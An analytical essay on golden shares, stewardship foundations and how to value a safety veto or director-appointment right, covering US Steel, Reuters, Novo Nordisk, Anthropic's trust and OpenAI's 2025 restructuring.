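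US Steel's share price doesn't show whether investors thought the golden share was harmless. The price stayed close to the amount Nippon had offered in 2023, but US Steel's shareholders were about to be bought out for a fixed sum in cash, so they had no reason to accept less because of the veto. Nippon would bear any later losses from it.

The president used the power within about three months. US Steel had decided to stop processing raw steel at its Granite City plant in Illinois. Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share, and the White House announced that it had blocked the decision (Associated Press, *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant*). Paoli (2025), in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the intervention. A warning was apparently enough, as it often will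 be when a company knows the holder can carry it out.

Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". The US Steel share now meets their standard for a fact. They also warn against measuring control by the number of stops, because the number of decisions that changed after a challenge may be a better measure. Outsiders can't count the plans that US Steel never proposed because it expected a refusal.

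The United Steelworkers union had opposed both the takeover and the golden share, but may benefit from the result. During contract talks in 2026, labour experts told Bloomberg Law that the veto gave the union some job protection it would normally have to bargain for (republished by Portside as *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal*, 2026). It could also press a rival steelmaker, Cleveland-Cliffs, to match those terms. The veto therefore has value for workers who neither hold it nor paid for it, as a safety veto might for the public.

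The golden share lets the president stop US Steel from moving jobs abroad, but not from moving them to nonunion American plants, which was one of the union's main worries. Some of the experts also thought that a company with less freedom to change its investments might be less willing to raise wages. The workers can't invoke the veto themselves, and one law professor called it "a wild card" under a president not known for supporting unions.

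The powers of the US Steel golden share belong to Trump, or someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to PublicSource, a Pittsburgh news outlet. About five months after the takeover, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025) appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board seat and named another Commerce official to exercise the consent rights. Both serve while they work for the government, unless the president directs otherwise. The share's holder is independent of US Steel's managers, but the officials who use its powers are not independent of the president.

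### One percent of a Chinese company

China's government has gained similar powers by buying very small stakes in technology companies, usually 1 percent of an important subsidiary. In 2020 a state-backed investor paid about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) for 1 percent of the main Chinese operating company of Weibo, a social network. The investor could appoint one of the operating company's three directors and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 another state-backed investor bought 1 percent of a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and also chose one of that subsidiary's three directors.

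The Weibo price implies that the whole subsidiary was worth about $150 million, when investors valued Weibo at several billion dollars. But a share in the subsidiary is not the same as a share in Weibo, whose profits reach its foreign shareholders through contracts between its companies. The gap between the two valuations therefore doesn't show that the state got its veto for less than nothing. Weibo also depends on licences from the state that was buying the stake, so, like Nippon, it had reasons to agree that were not reflected in the purchase price.

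The state's regulators already have so much power over these companies that it is hard to tell how much the board seat adds. The seat may matter mainly as a source of information, since a director can learn of a pending decision before the company announces it.

### Proposals for AI companies

American politicians and executives spent much of 2026 discussing public stakes in AI companies. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate by the libertarian Cato Institute that the Trump administration already held equity, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 private companies, and named chipmakers and mining companies among them. OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April (American Action Forum). By July, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI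 companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take 50 percent, and *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes it as covering the chip industry as well as AI developers.

Most of these plans are about sharing profits. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (2026), the law professor Avi-Yonah argues that control matters more and that the government should hold a golden share in each leading AI company. AI companies rarely pay dividends, so a government that wanted money from its stock would have to keep selling it, and might end up with only the golden share. He adds that the government could use the golden share to force the company to pay a dividend. A broad enough control right can therefore produce cash, even if it carries no formal claim to any. A safety veto limited to product releases would be much harder to use this way.

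Avi-Yonah also warns that if AI caused serious harm, voters might blame the politicians who could have stopped it. He treats this as a reason politicians might avoid taking a stake, but it would give those who took one a motive to use their powers carefully. Anthropic's trustees lack that motive because they don't answer to voters.

A large stake could instead make a government hesitate to delay a product, because it would have so much money to lose. At Anthropic's offer price, 5 percent of the company would have been worth about $55 billion. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) makes this argument using the example of Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. It argues that these holdings have made the government less willing to act on the climate and have not made the companies any greener. It favors keeping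 profit sharing separate from control of companies.

R Street opposes government stakes of any kind and fears that officials would use them to influence what AI models tell people. Its main examples, including Renault, Airbus and Deutsche Telekom, involve governments with large holdings of ordinary stock, so they are weak evidence about a narrow veto. The fear is still a good reason to define a veto tightly, because a government that could block a release for any reason could demand changes to a chatbot's political answers in return for its consent.

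### The share that protects Reuters

Private companies have used golden shares for decades. When the news agency Reuters listed in 1984, it issued a Founders Share to a separate company whose directors act as trustees. They protect the Reuters Trust Principles, which require the agency to stay independent and unbiased and never come under the control of any one interest. The share lets the trustees outvote all other shareholders to defend those principles, including when someone tries to take control without their approval. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights have sat on the committee that nominates trustees, which makes it hard for Reuters' managers to get their friends appointed.

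The trustees' hardest decision came in 2007, when the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family would own a little over half of the combined company, which the principles seemed to forbid. The trustees approved the deal after the family's holding company agreed to support the principles, and the new company kept the Founders Share.

The veto gave the trustees something to bargain with, and they asked for promises about the mission instead of money. A safety trust would probably do the same if a bidder approached it. Critics could call the decision a failure, since the trustees allowed what the share existed to prevent. The trustees could reply that a stronger company would protect independent journalism better than a rigid limit on ownership.

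Some newer businesses use golden shares to prevent their own sale. Under steward ownership, people who work in or closely with a company hold the votes but can't take its profits for themselves or sell it for personal gain. The German search engine Ecosia, which spends its profits on planting trees, adopted this model in 2018. The Purpose Foundation holds a 1 percent stake with no claim on profits. It can veto a sale of the company or a change to the rules that protect it, but otherwise doesn't intervene in the business.

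Such a veto costs little to run because the foundation rarely has to decide anything, and it can recognise an attempt to sell a search engine without understanding how search engines work. A body that judges whether a new AI model is safe to release needs far more staff and information, and the money to pay for them.

### Foundations that own companies

Industrial foundations are charities or similar bodies that control ordinary businesses, and they are especially common in Denmark. The best known, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, it has about 77 percent of the votes and 28 percent of the equity. The wedge between the two is about 49 percentage points, and the foundation's share of the votes is about 2.75 times its share of the equity. An investor who had read the research on dual-class companies would worry about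 a gap that large.

Yet foundation-owned companies have done reasonably well. Thomsen and Rose (2004) found that those on the Copenhagen exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. Thomsen and colleagues (2018) later found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. Supporters of steward ownership often cite Danish figures according to which such companies are about six times as likely as others to last 40 years.

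The survival figure probably overstates how much foundations help companies survive. Founders tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, and a business that has lasted 30 years is more likely than a new one to last another 40. A foundation may also keep a company alive when selling it would have been better for its owners, so survival does not prove good management. The performance studies partly avoid these problems, but most of them cover Denmark, where regulation and a long tradition may help foundation-controlled companies.

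Foundations also have much more at stake than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Novo Nordisk lost $10 billion in value, its foundation would lose $2.8 billion that it could otherwise spend on grants, so it has a strong reason to watch the managers. The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position because it also owns a large stake. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, so the Danish evidence does little to show whether trustees without one would supervise a company well.

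The Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk in October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The foundation wanted faster and wider changes to the board than the directors would accept. The chair and six other directors announced that they would leave, and the foundation's chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as chair of the company. Other shareholders could not have prevented these changes.

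The episode shows that a foundation can replace most of a board within weeks, which a safety body might need to do in an emergency. But the dispute was about commercial performance, so both its income and its duty to the company gave the foundation a reason to act. It is much less clear that a foundation would act as quickly to stop a product that was making money.

### Triggers, holders and enforcers

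No study has systematically compared vetoes held for a purpose, so conclusions about what makes them work rest on a few cases. Belgium's golden shares survived in court largely because they covered a short list of decisions and required the minister to give reasons. Limiting a veto to specific decisions makes it easier to defend, less costly to investors and harder to abuse for money or politics. But the list can leave out a harmful decision, as the steelworkers found when the US Steel veto did not cover moves to non-union plants.

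OpenAI's safety committee has the opposite problem. Its power to halt releases is broad enough to cover dangers that nobody has foreseen, but investors have little basis for predicting when the committee will use it. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty without limiting the committee's power by publishing a list of events that always trigger a formal decision, such as a failed security test, and requiring the committee to give written reasons whether or not it stops the release.

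Independence from management matters for foundations as well as for vetoes. Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies owned by foundations and found that the companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management. They measured only financial performance, and well-run companies might find it easier to keep that distance. Still, the finding fits the reason for having a separate body. Novo Nordisk reduced the distance in 2025 by giving the company's board and its foundation's board the same chair, and the OpenAI Foundation shares many directors with its business.

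Somebody outside the company also has to supervise the holder. In Denmark, a public authority oversees industrial foundations and can remove board members who neglect their duties. A foundation there can't change its charter without official approval. State attorneys general in the US have a similar role for charities such as the OpenAI Foundation, and Pennsylvania's attorney general used that role to oppose the Hershey trust's attempt to sell its chocolate company.

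Anthropic's trust relies on the company and its long-standing stockholders to enforce it. They have good reason to sue if the trustees obstruct a profitable product without cause. If the trustees never objected to anything, the company and stockholders entitled to complain would have gained from the trustees' inaction.

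## How can a safety veto or a right to appoint directors be valued?

The £1 refund on a British golden share had little to do with what the veto was worth. To value a safety veto or an appointment right properly, someone has to separate four amounts:

- its market price, or what a buyer would pay for it
- its cost to shareholders, or the profit they expect to lose because of it
- its worth to the mission, or the harm it should prevent
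- the trust it earns from customers, staff and regulators, which can make shareholders money.

A right can cost shareholders money even if nobody ever trades it. In *The Value of Control*, Aswath Damodaran (2005) values control by multiplying the chance that a company's management will change by the value that the change would add. A company worth $100 million under its present managers and $150 million under better ones should trade at $145 million if investors see a 90 percent chance of change. Golden shares lower that chance, which lowers the price of the ordinary shares. If a golden share cut the chance to 50 percent, the company would trade at $125 million, a loss to shareholders of $20 million.

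### Eighteen votes in a potato company

Richard Simplot died in 1993 owning 18 of the 76.445 voting shares in his family's company, an Idaho food and fertilizer business. Three siblings owned the rest. The company also had about 141,000 nonvoting shares with the same right to dividends, though it had never paid a dividend. For estate tax, his estate valued each voting share at $2,650, the same as a nonvoting share, while the tax authorities first valued each voting share at $801,994.

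The Tax Court assigned all the voting shares together a premium of 3 percent of the company's $830 million equity, or $24.9 million. It divided this equally among the shares and took off 35 percent because they were hard to sell, which left each one worth $215,539. It reasoned that a patient buyer could gradually gain influence over the company.

Two of three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the Tax Court's premium for voting shares in *Estate of Richard Simplot v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001). The Tax Court had imagined particular buyers, such as a competitor or a supplier, when the law required a hypothetical one. It had also valued complete control and divided that value among the voting shares, although the estate's 18 shares could not elect a director. And nobody had shown that the votes would bring a buyer an "increased economic advantage". The other shareholders could sue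 if the company gave special deals to businesses owned by the voting shareholders. The majority therefore held that a voting share in a minority holding was worth no more than a nonvoting share.

The third judge thought the siblings would pay a great deal for the votes. If one of them, Scott, bought the 18 shares, he would control 52.9 percent of the vote. If the other two bought them, they would together control 70.65 percent. The siblings and their descendants' trusts also held a lot of nonvoting stock, so whoever gained control could profit from that stock by declaring dividends or listing the company. A buyer with no other shares could profit by offering the 18 votes to both sides.

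The dissent is the better guide to what the votes would have sold for, because it starts with the people who had a reason to buy them. The majority's test suits a tax authority, which has to prove its figure. Anthropic's Class T is much more powerful than Simplot's shares, since it already elects most of the board. But the majority said that even a controlling block warrants no premium unless its buyer could gain from it, so a court using that test might still value Class T at almost nothing, and would not count its value to the public.

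### The yearly cost of a veto

Suppose Lantern has grown into an AI company worth $1 trillion. Its special share now belongs to a trust and carries no board seats, only a veto over the release of new models. Each year there is a 5 percent chance of a disputed release. If a dispute arises, there is a 40 percent chance that the trust blocks the release, and each block costs shareholders $50 billion. Their expected loss is

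yearly cost = p × b × L = 0.05 × 0.40 × $50 billion = $1 billion

Here p is the yearly chance of a dispute, b is the chance that the trust blocks the release, and L is the loss from each block. If the same expected loss continues every year, its value today is the yearly cost divided by the discount rate, r:

cost of the veto = p × b × L / r = $1 billion / 0.10 = $10 billion

The veto costs shareholders about 1 percent of the company's value, even though the trust would use it only once every 50 years on average.

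The cost of the veto depends on how long it lasts and how quickly the company grows. If the losses grew by 4 percent a year along with Lantern, the divisor would be 0.10 − 0.04, and the cost would be $16.7 billion. If the veto expired after five years and the losses didn't grow, the cost would be $3.8 billion.

It is hard to say whether $50 billion is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so losing all sales for three months would account for only about a third of the $50 billion. The rest would have to come from other damage, such as customers leaving permanently for a rival.

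The formula also needs separate estimates for each kind of decision the veto covers. Fried and Reiter (2026) note in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that OpenAI's safety committee can block any action by the business related to safety and security. That could include decisions about how the company stores a model or who can use it, each with its own likelihood and cost.

A veto can slow even decisions that nobody blocks. Fried, a Harvard law professor, says that needing the agreement of Anthropic's trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). If such delays cost Lantern $200 million a year, they would add $2 billion to the cost of the veto.

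### Prices that both sides could accept

Lantern's shareholders should pay up to $10 billion to remove the veto, but the trust has to consider what the public would lose. Suppose each blocked release would have had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm to the public. If q is that chance and H is the harm,

public worth = p × b × q × H / r = 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.01 × $5 trillion / 0.10 = $10 billion

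The trust's reservation price is then also $10 billion. The table shows what happens if the blocked releases are safer or more dangerous than assumed.

| Chance of disaster per blocked release | Least the trust should accept | Most shareholders should pay | Prices acceptable to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion to $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion only |
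| 2% | $20 billion | $10 billion | None |

The veto costs shareholders as much as it is worth to the public when q × H = L, which for Lantern means a 1 percent chance of disaster. The frequency of disputes doesn't affect this break-even point because it changes both amounts by the same proportion. A trust and a company can therefore disagree about how often the veto will be used and still agree on whether a sale makes sense, but they have to agree on how dangerous the blocked releases would be.

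They also have to use the same discount rate. Investors may want a return of 10 percent a year from a risky AI company, but a trust might not discount harm to people in ten years that steeply. At a 2 percent rate, the same protection would be worth $50 billion to the trust, and even a 0.5 percent chance of disaster would give it a reservation price of $25 billion. Shareholders would still offer no more than $10 billion.

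The trust's minimum price also assumes that each dollar it receives buys a dollar's worth of public protection. If its grants prevented only 50 cents of harm per dollar, it would need $20 billion to replace a veto worth $10 billion. If they prevented $4 of harm per dollar, $2.5 billion would be enough. Whether a mission-bound holder should give up a veto for money is also partly a legal question, because its duties may forbid the sale even at a price that meets this minimum.

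The veto holder may also own shares. A foundation with a quarter of Lantern's stock would gain $2.5 billion when the veto ended, so with a 1 percent chance of disaster it could accept $7.5 billion for the veto. The other shareholders would gain $7.5 billion, so they would pay no more than that. The foundation's stake lowers the price but doesn't make a sale any more worthwhile.

The market price could be much lower than any of these amounts. An investor who owned a tenth of Lantern would gain only $1 billion if the veto disappeared, so they would bid no more than that plus the value of any private benefits. The company could pay the full $10 billion because the money would come from all its shareholders.

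But a buyer might plan to keep the veto and charge for consent. A disputed release has a 5 percent chance of coming up each year and is worth $50 billion to shareholders. A buyer that could collect the whole $50 billion each time would expect $2.5 billion a year, which is worth $25 billion at a 10 percent discount rate. Lawsuits and the charter would probably prevent anyone from getting that much. Even so, the highest bidder for a safety veto might be someone who intended to sell permission for unsafe releases, and that buyer could bid more than the trust's reservation price, which is $20 billion at a 2 percent chance of disaster.

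### When shareholders should want to keep the veto

The veto may also raise Lantern's profits. A hospital might choose its models because the company can't release them over the trust's objection, researchers might accept lower pay to work there, and regulators might approve its products faster. If these benefits are worth $20 billion, removing the veto would save shareholders $10 billion but cost them $20 billion. They would be $10 billion worse off even if the trust gave up the veto for free, so they should pay nothing to remove it.

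But $20 billion is a lot to assume. At a 10 percent discount rate, the veto would have to bring in $2 billion of extra profit every year. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in the third quarter of 2026, that would take about $18 billion of extra sales a year, more than a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Savings on pay or faster approvals could supply some of the profit instead.

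There isn't much evidence about how outsiders respond. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount its stock, particularly if that status became an issue again, as it arguably had in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A commitment that attracts a hospital could therefore put off a defence department. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down how much the company would pay for safety, which would be surprising if investors clearly saw safety as a source of profit.

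A company could estimate how much confidence a safety veto earns it by asking customers why they chose it, or by comparing sales and job acceptances before and after a change in the powers of the trust that holds the veto. It would have to separate the effect of the veto from that of its wider reputation for safety. Customers who have never heard of the trust may just like how the models behave.

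### How often an appointment right decides the outcome

Appointment rights are harder to value because directors vote on everything from budgets to mergers. One approach is to estimate how often the directors a holder appoints decide the result. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to do this for legislatures and committees in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954).

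The Shapley-Shubik index measures a voter's power using every order in which voters could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the pivotal voter is the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A voter's score is the fraction of orders in which that voter is pivotal, so the scores add up to 1. Directors who always vote together count as a single voter with several votes.

On a board of seven where four votes win, a bloc of four directors is pivotal regardless of the order in which voters join, so it scores 1 and the other three directors score 0. If one of the four becomes independent and the three directors outside the bloc form their own, the board has three voters, with three, one and three votes, who can join in six orders.

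| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivotal voter |
|---|---|---|
| Trust's bloc, independent, other bloc | 3, 4, 7 | Independent |
| Trust's bloc, other bloc, independent | 3, 6, 7 | Other bloc |
| Independent, trust's bloc, other bloc | 1, 4, 7 | Trust's bloc |
| Independent, other bloc, trust's bloc | 1, 4, 7 | Other bloc |
| Other bloc, trust's bloc, independent | 3, 6, 7 | Trust's bloc |
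| Other bloc, independent, trust's bloc | 3, 4, 7 | Independent |

Each is pivotal twice, so each scores 1/3. The independent director has one vote but as much power as a bloc of three, because any two of the three voters make a majority. The trust's share of the seats has fallen only from 57 to 43 percent, but its score has fallen from 1 to 1/3. This could happen at Anthropic if the trust, facing an employee vote on its fourth seat, chose someone who would not reliably side with its other directors.

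The score also depends on whether the remaining directors vote together. If the other three voted separately instead of as a bloc, the trust's three directors would together score 3/5, and each of the four remaining directors would score 1/10. A trust that has lost its majority can therefore regain some power if its opponents disagree.

The value of a right to appoint directors also depends on the voting rule. Fried and Reiter report that before the listing, some decisions by Anthropic's board could require either the vote of a particular director elected by investors or the votes of at least 61 percent of the directors. Four of seven directors is 57 percent, so the trust's four directors would have needed a vote from one of the other three. If those three voted as a bloc, each side would score 1/2.

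That loss would matter less for stopping a release than for changing the company's leadership. The trust's four directors could still withhold their votes from any decision covered by the rule, but they could not pass one alone. The index gives the same weight to blocking decisions as to passing them, although a body created to prevent disasters may care far more about blocking.

Researchers disagree about how useful these measures are for companies. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) found that the measures had not been widely accepted for measuring shareholder voting, partly because of inconsistencies and conceptual problems. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of later work, calls the Shapley-Shubik index a key tool for analysing corporate control.

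Different indices can also give different answers. *De Facto Control* (2017) counts the winning coalitions that would lose without a given shareholder, ignoring the order in which members join. If three shareholders have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the votes and a decision needs 67 percent, this method gives the largest shareholder 60 percent of the power, while the Shapley-Shubik index gives it 67 percent. If a simple majority is enough, both methods give each shareholder a third.

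### From a score to a price

Multiplying the score by the value of controlling the company may misprice a holding, because a fraction of the power to control a company may not be worth the same fraction of the price of control. In the Simplot case, Richard's 18 voting shares score 1/6, Scott's score 1/2 and the other two siblings' holdings score 1/6 each. One-sixth of the Tax Court's $24.9 million premium is about $4.2 million, compared with $5.9 million if the premium is divided equally among the voting shares. The appeal judges' objection would apply to both figures.

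The market price of votes can't replace the index either, because in Levit and colleagues' model it reflects only the value of one more vote.

A better method is to estimate how particular directors would vote on particular decisions. Suppose Lantern's trust has no veto but appoints four of the seven directors, the board must approve every disputed release, and the other three directors always vote to release. If the trust's four directors always vote together, they can block any release they oppose, which is 40 percent of the time. If one of the four becomes independent and supports the others in only half of those cases, the chance of a block falls to 20 percent. The cost to shareholders then falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, and the public worth also halves.

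The trust's power would have fallen by two-thirds as measured by the index. The index is calculated as if directors were equally likely to join a voting coalition in any order, which is reasonable when designing a board whose members aren't yet known. Once the directors are known, their records and interests are better evidence of how they will vote. The trust would be unable to block anything if the independent director always sided with management, but its power would be unchanged if that director always sided with it.

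This calculation covers only disputed releases. A full valuation would also include the effect of the trust's directors on every other board decision, such as the choice of chief executive, the safety budget or a sale of the company. For each decision, the value is the chance that these directors change the result multiplied by how much the change is worth, so decisions on which the whole board agrees add nothing, however important they are.

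### Risks that nobody can measure

Whether Lantern's trust should consider selling its veto depends on whether the chance of disaster is 0.5 or 2 percent, and no one could measure that difference. At one block every 50 years, Lantern would need 5,000 years to block 100 releases. Even then, no one could observe what those releases would have done, because they were blocked.

Safety tests and disasters in other industries can narrow the range of estimates for the chance of disaster, but the final figure is still a guess. A trust considering an offer should therefore calculate the chance at which it would be indifferent between accepting and refusing, L / H, and ask whether it is confident that the true chance is lower. It should be wary of estimates from anyone who would profit from the sale. The size of the harm, H, is also a guess. If H were $50 trillion instead of $5 trillion, the trust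 would be indifferent at a chance of 0.1 percent.

Disputes may also come in clusters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the trust will have no reason to block anything for the next ten years, and a 10 percent chance of a dangerous decade in which it has a 20 percent chance of blocking a release each year. The average chance of a block is still 2 percent a year, so the expected cost is still $1 billion a year. But after the first block, everyone would know that the dangerous decade had begun, and the expected cost would jump to $10 billion a year. The veto's worth to the public would rise just as sharply, so a trust that had sold its veto the year before would have received far too little.

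Each block would cost Lantern less than $50 billion if a shared danger forced every leading AI company to hold back its models, because Lantern would lose fewer customers to rivals. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Mistaken vetoes

The best-known case of a mission-bound board making a costly decision is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, that board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel.

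Fried and Reiter estimate that Unilever, then worth about $150 billion, quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the decision, because Unilever also published disappointing results that month. The case still shows that a board's decision can cost investors more than the business it oversees is worth, since boycotts and pension fund withdrawals hit the parent company too.

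The directors didn't get what they wanted either, because in 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to keep selling the ice cream. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for decisions that harm investors and also set back the mission. They also apply it to OpenAI's attempt to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, because he soon returned as chief executive and most of the directors left.

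Two failures are too few to give a reliable error rate, especially since Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had this kind of arrangement. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. But their argument shows a gap in the veto formula, which assumes that every block prevents the harm it was meant to.

After a block, rivals might release an equally dangerous model anyway, or the engineers might leave and build it elsewhere. If either happened after half of Lantern's blocks, the public value of blocking at a 2 percent chance of disaster would fall from $20 billion to $10 billion. Shareholders would still lose $50 billion from each block. The trust's reservation price would then be the same as if the risk were half as large and blocking always prevented it.

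Better judgment by the trust would help both shareholders and the public. Suppose half of the releases it blocks are harmless and the other half each have a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The average risk is 1 percent, so the veto costs shareholders $10 billion and is worth $10 billion to the public. If the trust could identify and allow the harmless releases, the cost to shareholders would fall to $5 billion and the veto's value to the public would stay at $10 billion. Shareholders should therefore be willing to pay up to $5 billion for testing that let the trust do this, and they would have less reason to buy out its veto.

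### A veto that nobody uses

If all the estimates are correct, Lantern's trust has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without blocking a release, so ten such years would not prove to a buyer that the veto has no value. The company may also have avoided disputes by testing its models earlier or dropping risky projects because it expected the trust to refuse.

The formula counts only blocked releases, so it leaves out the cost and benefit of this deterrence. If deterrence led Lantern to spend an extra $200 million a year on testing, the cost to shareholders would rise by $2 billion. If the testing reduced the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, and the public worth would rise by $5 billion.

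Stockholders can also deter the trust. Before Anthropic listed, a large enough majority of them could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Fried expects that trustees facing this threat would back down if investors strongly opposed their plans. This threat would lower the chance that the trust blocks a disputed release, even if stockholders never carried it out. A decade without a veto could therefore mean that the company had become careful or that the trustees had become reluctant to oppose investors.

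### Harm to people outside the company

Shareholders would bear some of the harm from a disaster. If a disaster would also wipe out Lantern's $1 trillion value, blocking a release with a 1 percent chance of disaster would save shareholders an expected $10 billion. This would reduce their net loss from the block from $50 billion to $40 billion, and the veto would cost $8 billion. At a 5 percent chance, the expected saving would equal the whole $50 billion, so well-informed shareholders would have no financial reason to oppose the block.

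The rest of the harm belongs in the price a mission-bound holder would accept, but not in the price shareholders are willing to pay. Courts and tax authorities that use fair market value will usually leave this harm out, so a trustee shouldn't treat their figure as a fair offer.

The holder of a veto or appointment right should weigh shareholders' losses according to its own purpose. The OpenAI Foundation pursues only its mission. Anthropic's trust, according to Fried and Reiter, has the same three objectives as the company, so its trustees may also consider stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects.

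If trustees weighed a dollar lost by shareholders the same as a dollar of public harm, a payment from shareholders would not by itself change their decision, because it would only move money from one group they care about to another. At a 2 percent chance of disaster, Lantern's veto prevents $20 billion of harm at a cost of $10 billion, so these trustees should refuse any price unless they could do much more good with the money than shareholders would. At 0.5 percent, the veto prevents only $5 billion of harm at the same cost, and they should be willing to give it up for nothing. Fried and Reiter say that Anthropic's trustees can balance the three objectives however they wish, so two groups of trustees with identical estimates of the risk could set very different prices.

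## What was paid for control in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring?

The OpenAI Foundation kept most of its control of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring, so nobody paid it for control. It gave up a claim on the company's largest possible profits in return for shares and a warrant. In December 2024, OpenAI had planned for the nonprofit to give up control as well, reportedly for a stake worth about $30 billion. Two months later, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. These prices cover different sets of rights, so subtracting one from another doesn't give a price for control.

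### Profits above the caps

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, because donations could not pay for the computing power it needed. Investors and employees could receive profits only up to a cap, which Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts at 100 times the value of what they originally held. Any profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

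The nonprofit also received a capped stake in exchange for the assets it moved into the company. An independent valuation supported that exchange, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites 2023 press reports that put the stake at about 2 percent. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by a former OpenAI employee and several nonprofit lawyers, who opposed the original plan.

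The claim on profits above the caps worked like an option:

payment to the nonprofit = total profits − total caps, or zero if the caps are higher

Suppose OpenAI had a 95 percent chance of earning profits worth $250 billion in today's money and a 5 percent chance of earning $5 trillion. Its expected profits would be worth about $488 billion. If the caps added up to $1 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would pay nothing in the likely case and $4 trillion in the other, so it would be worth $200 billion (0.05 × $4 trillion), or 41 percent of expected profits. If the caps added up to $3 trillion, the claim would be worth $100 billion, or 21 percent.

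OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the profit caps that applied before the restructuring, so outsiders can't tell which of these cases is closer to the truth. Press valuations don't help much, because investors in a funding round were buying capped interests and had no reason to pay for profits above their caps. A valuation based on what they paid may therefore leave out most of the nonprofit's claim.

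### About $30 billion for everything

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care, education and science, but it would have had no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI's lawyers later said that many potential investors had turned the company down in recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest made their funding conditional on changes to its structure.

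OpenAI never announced what the nonprofit would get. Press reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion. Investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October, and it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $340 billion. From these figures, Not For Private Gain calculates that the nonprofit would have owned roughly 9 to 19 percent of the company. The new stake would have replaced the nonprofit's capped stake, its claim on profits above the caps and its control of the company. If the two profit claims alone were worth $30 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing for giving up control.

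### The $97.4 billion bid

A consortium led by Musk's AI company, xAI, made the bid in February 2025, six months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its original mission. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, later testified that it was surprising to see for-profit investors try to buy the nonprofit, given "the spirit of the lawsuit", as Hairsine (2026) reports in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*.

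The bid was more than three times the reported $30 billion, and whoever bought the nonprofit's whole position would have acquired the same three things that it was about to give up:

bid = capped stake + profits above the caps + control

A 2 percent capped stake would have been worth $3 billion to $7 billion at the valuations of the time. That leaves more than $90 billion for the profits above the caps and for control, but the bid doesn't show how the bidders divided that amount. Someone who thought OpenAI would one day earn trillions might have paid the whole $90 billion for the profits above the caps and nothing extra for control. A rival who doubted that OpenAI would ever reach the caps might have paid almost all of it for control.

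Musk's company xAI competed with OpenAI, so he had a reason to want control that most other buyers would not have. A rival can gain from controlling a company by slowing it down, merging with it or learning its plans.

The bidders may not have expected to buy anything. OpenAI's lawyers called the bid a pretext for disrupting its fundraising, and cited a report that Musk's lawyers had said he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. The $97.4 billion offer made it much harder for OpenAI to give the nonprofit $30 billion for the same rights. A bidder who wanted that effect could offer a high price at little risk, provided the nonprofit was sure to refuse.

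The bid also made control more useful to OpenAI's existing leaders. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which could help it resist an unwanted takeover.

### Keeping control and exchanging the profit claim

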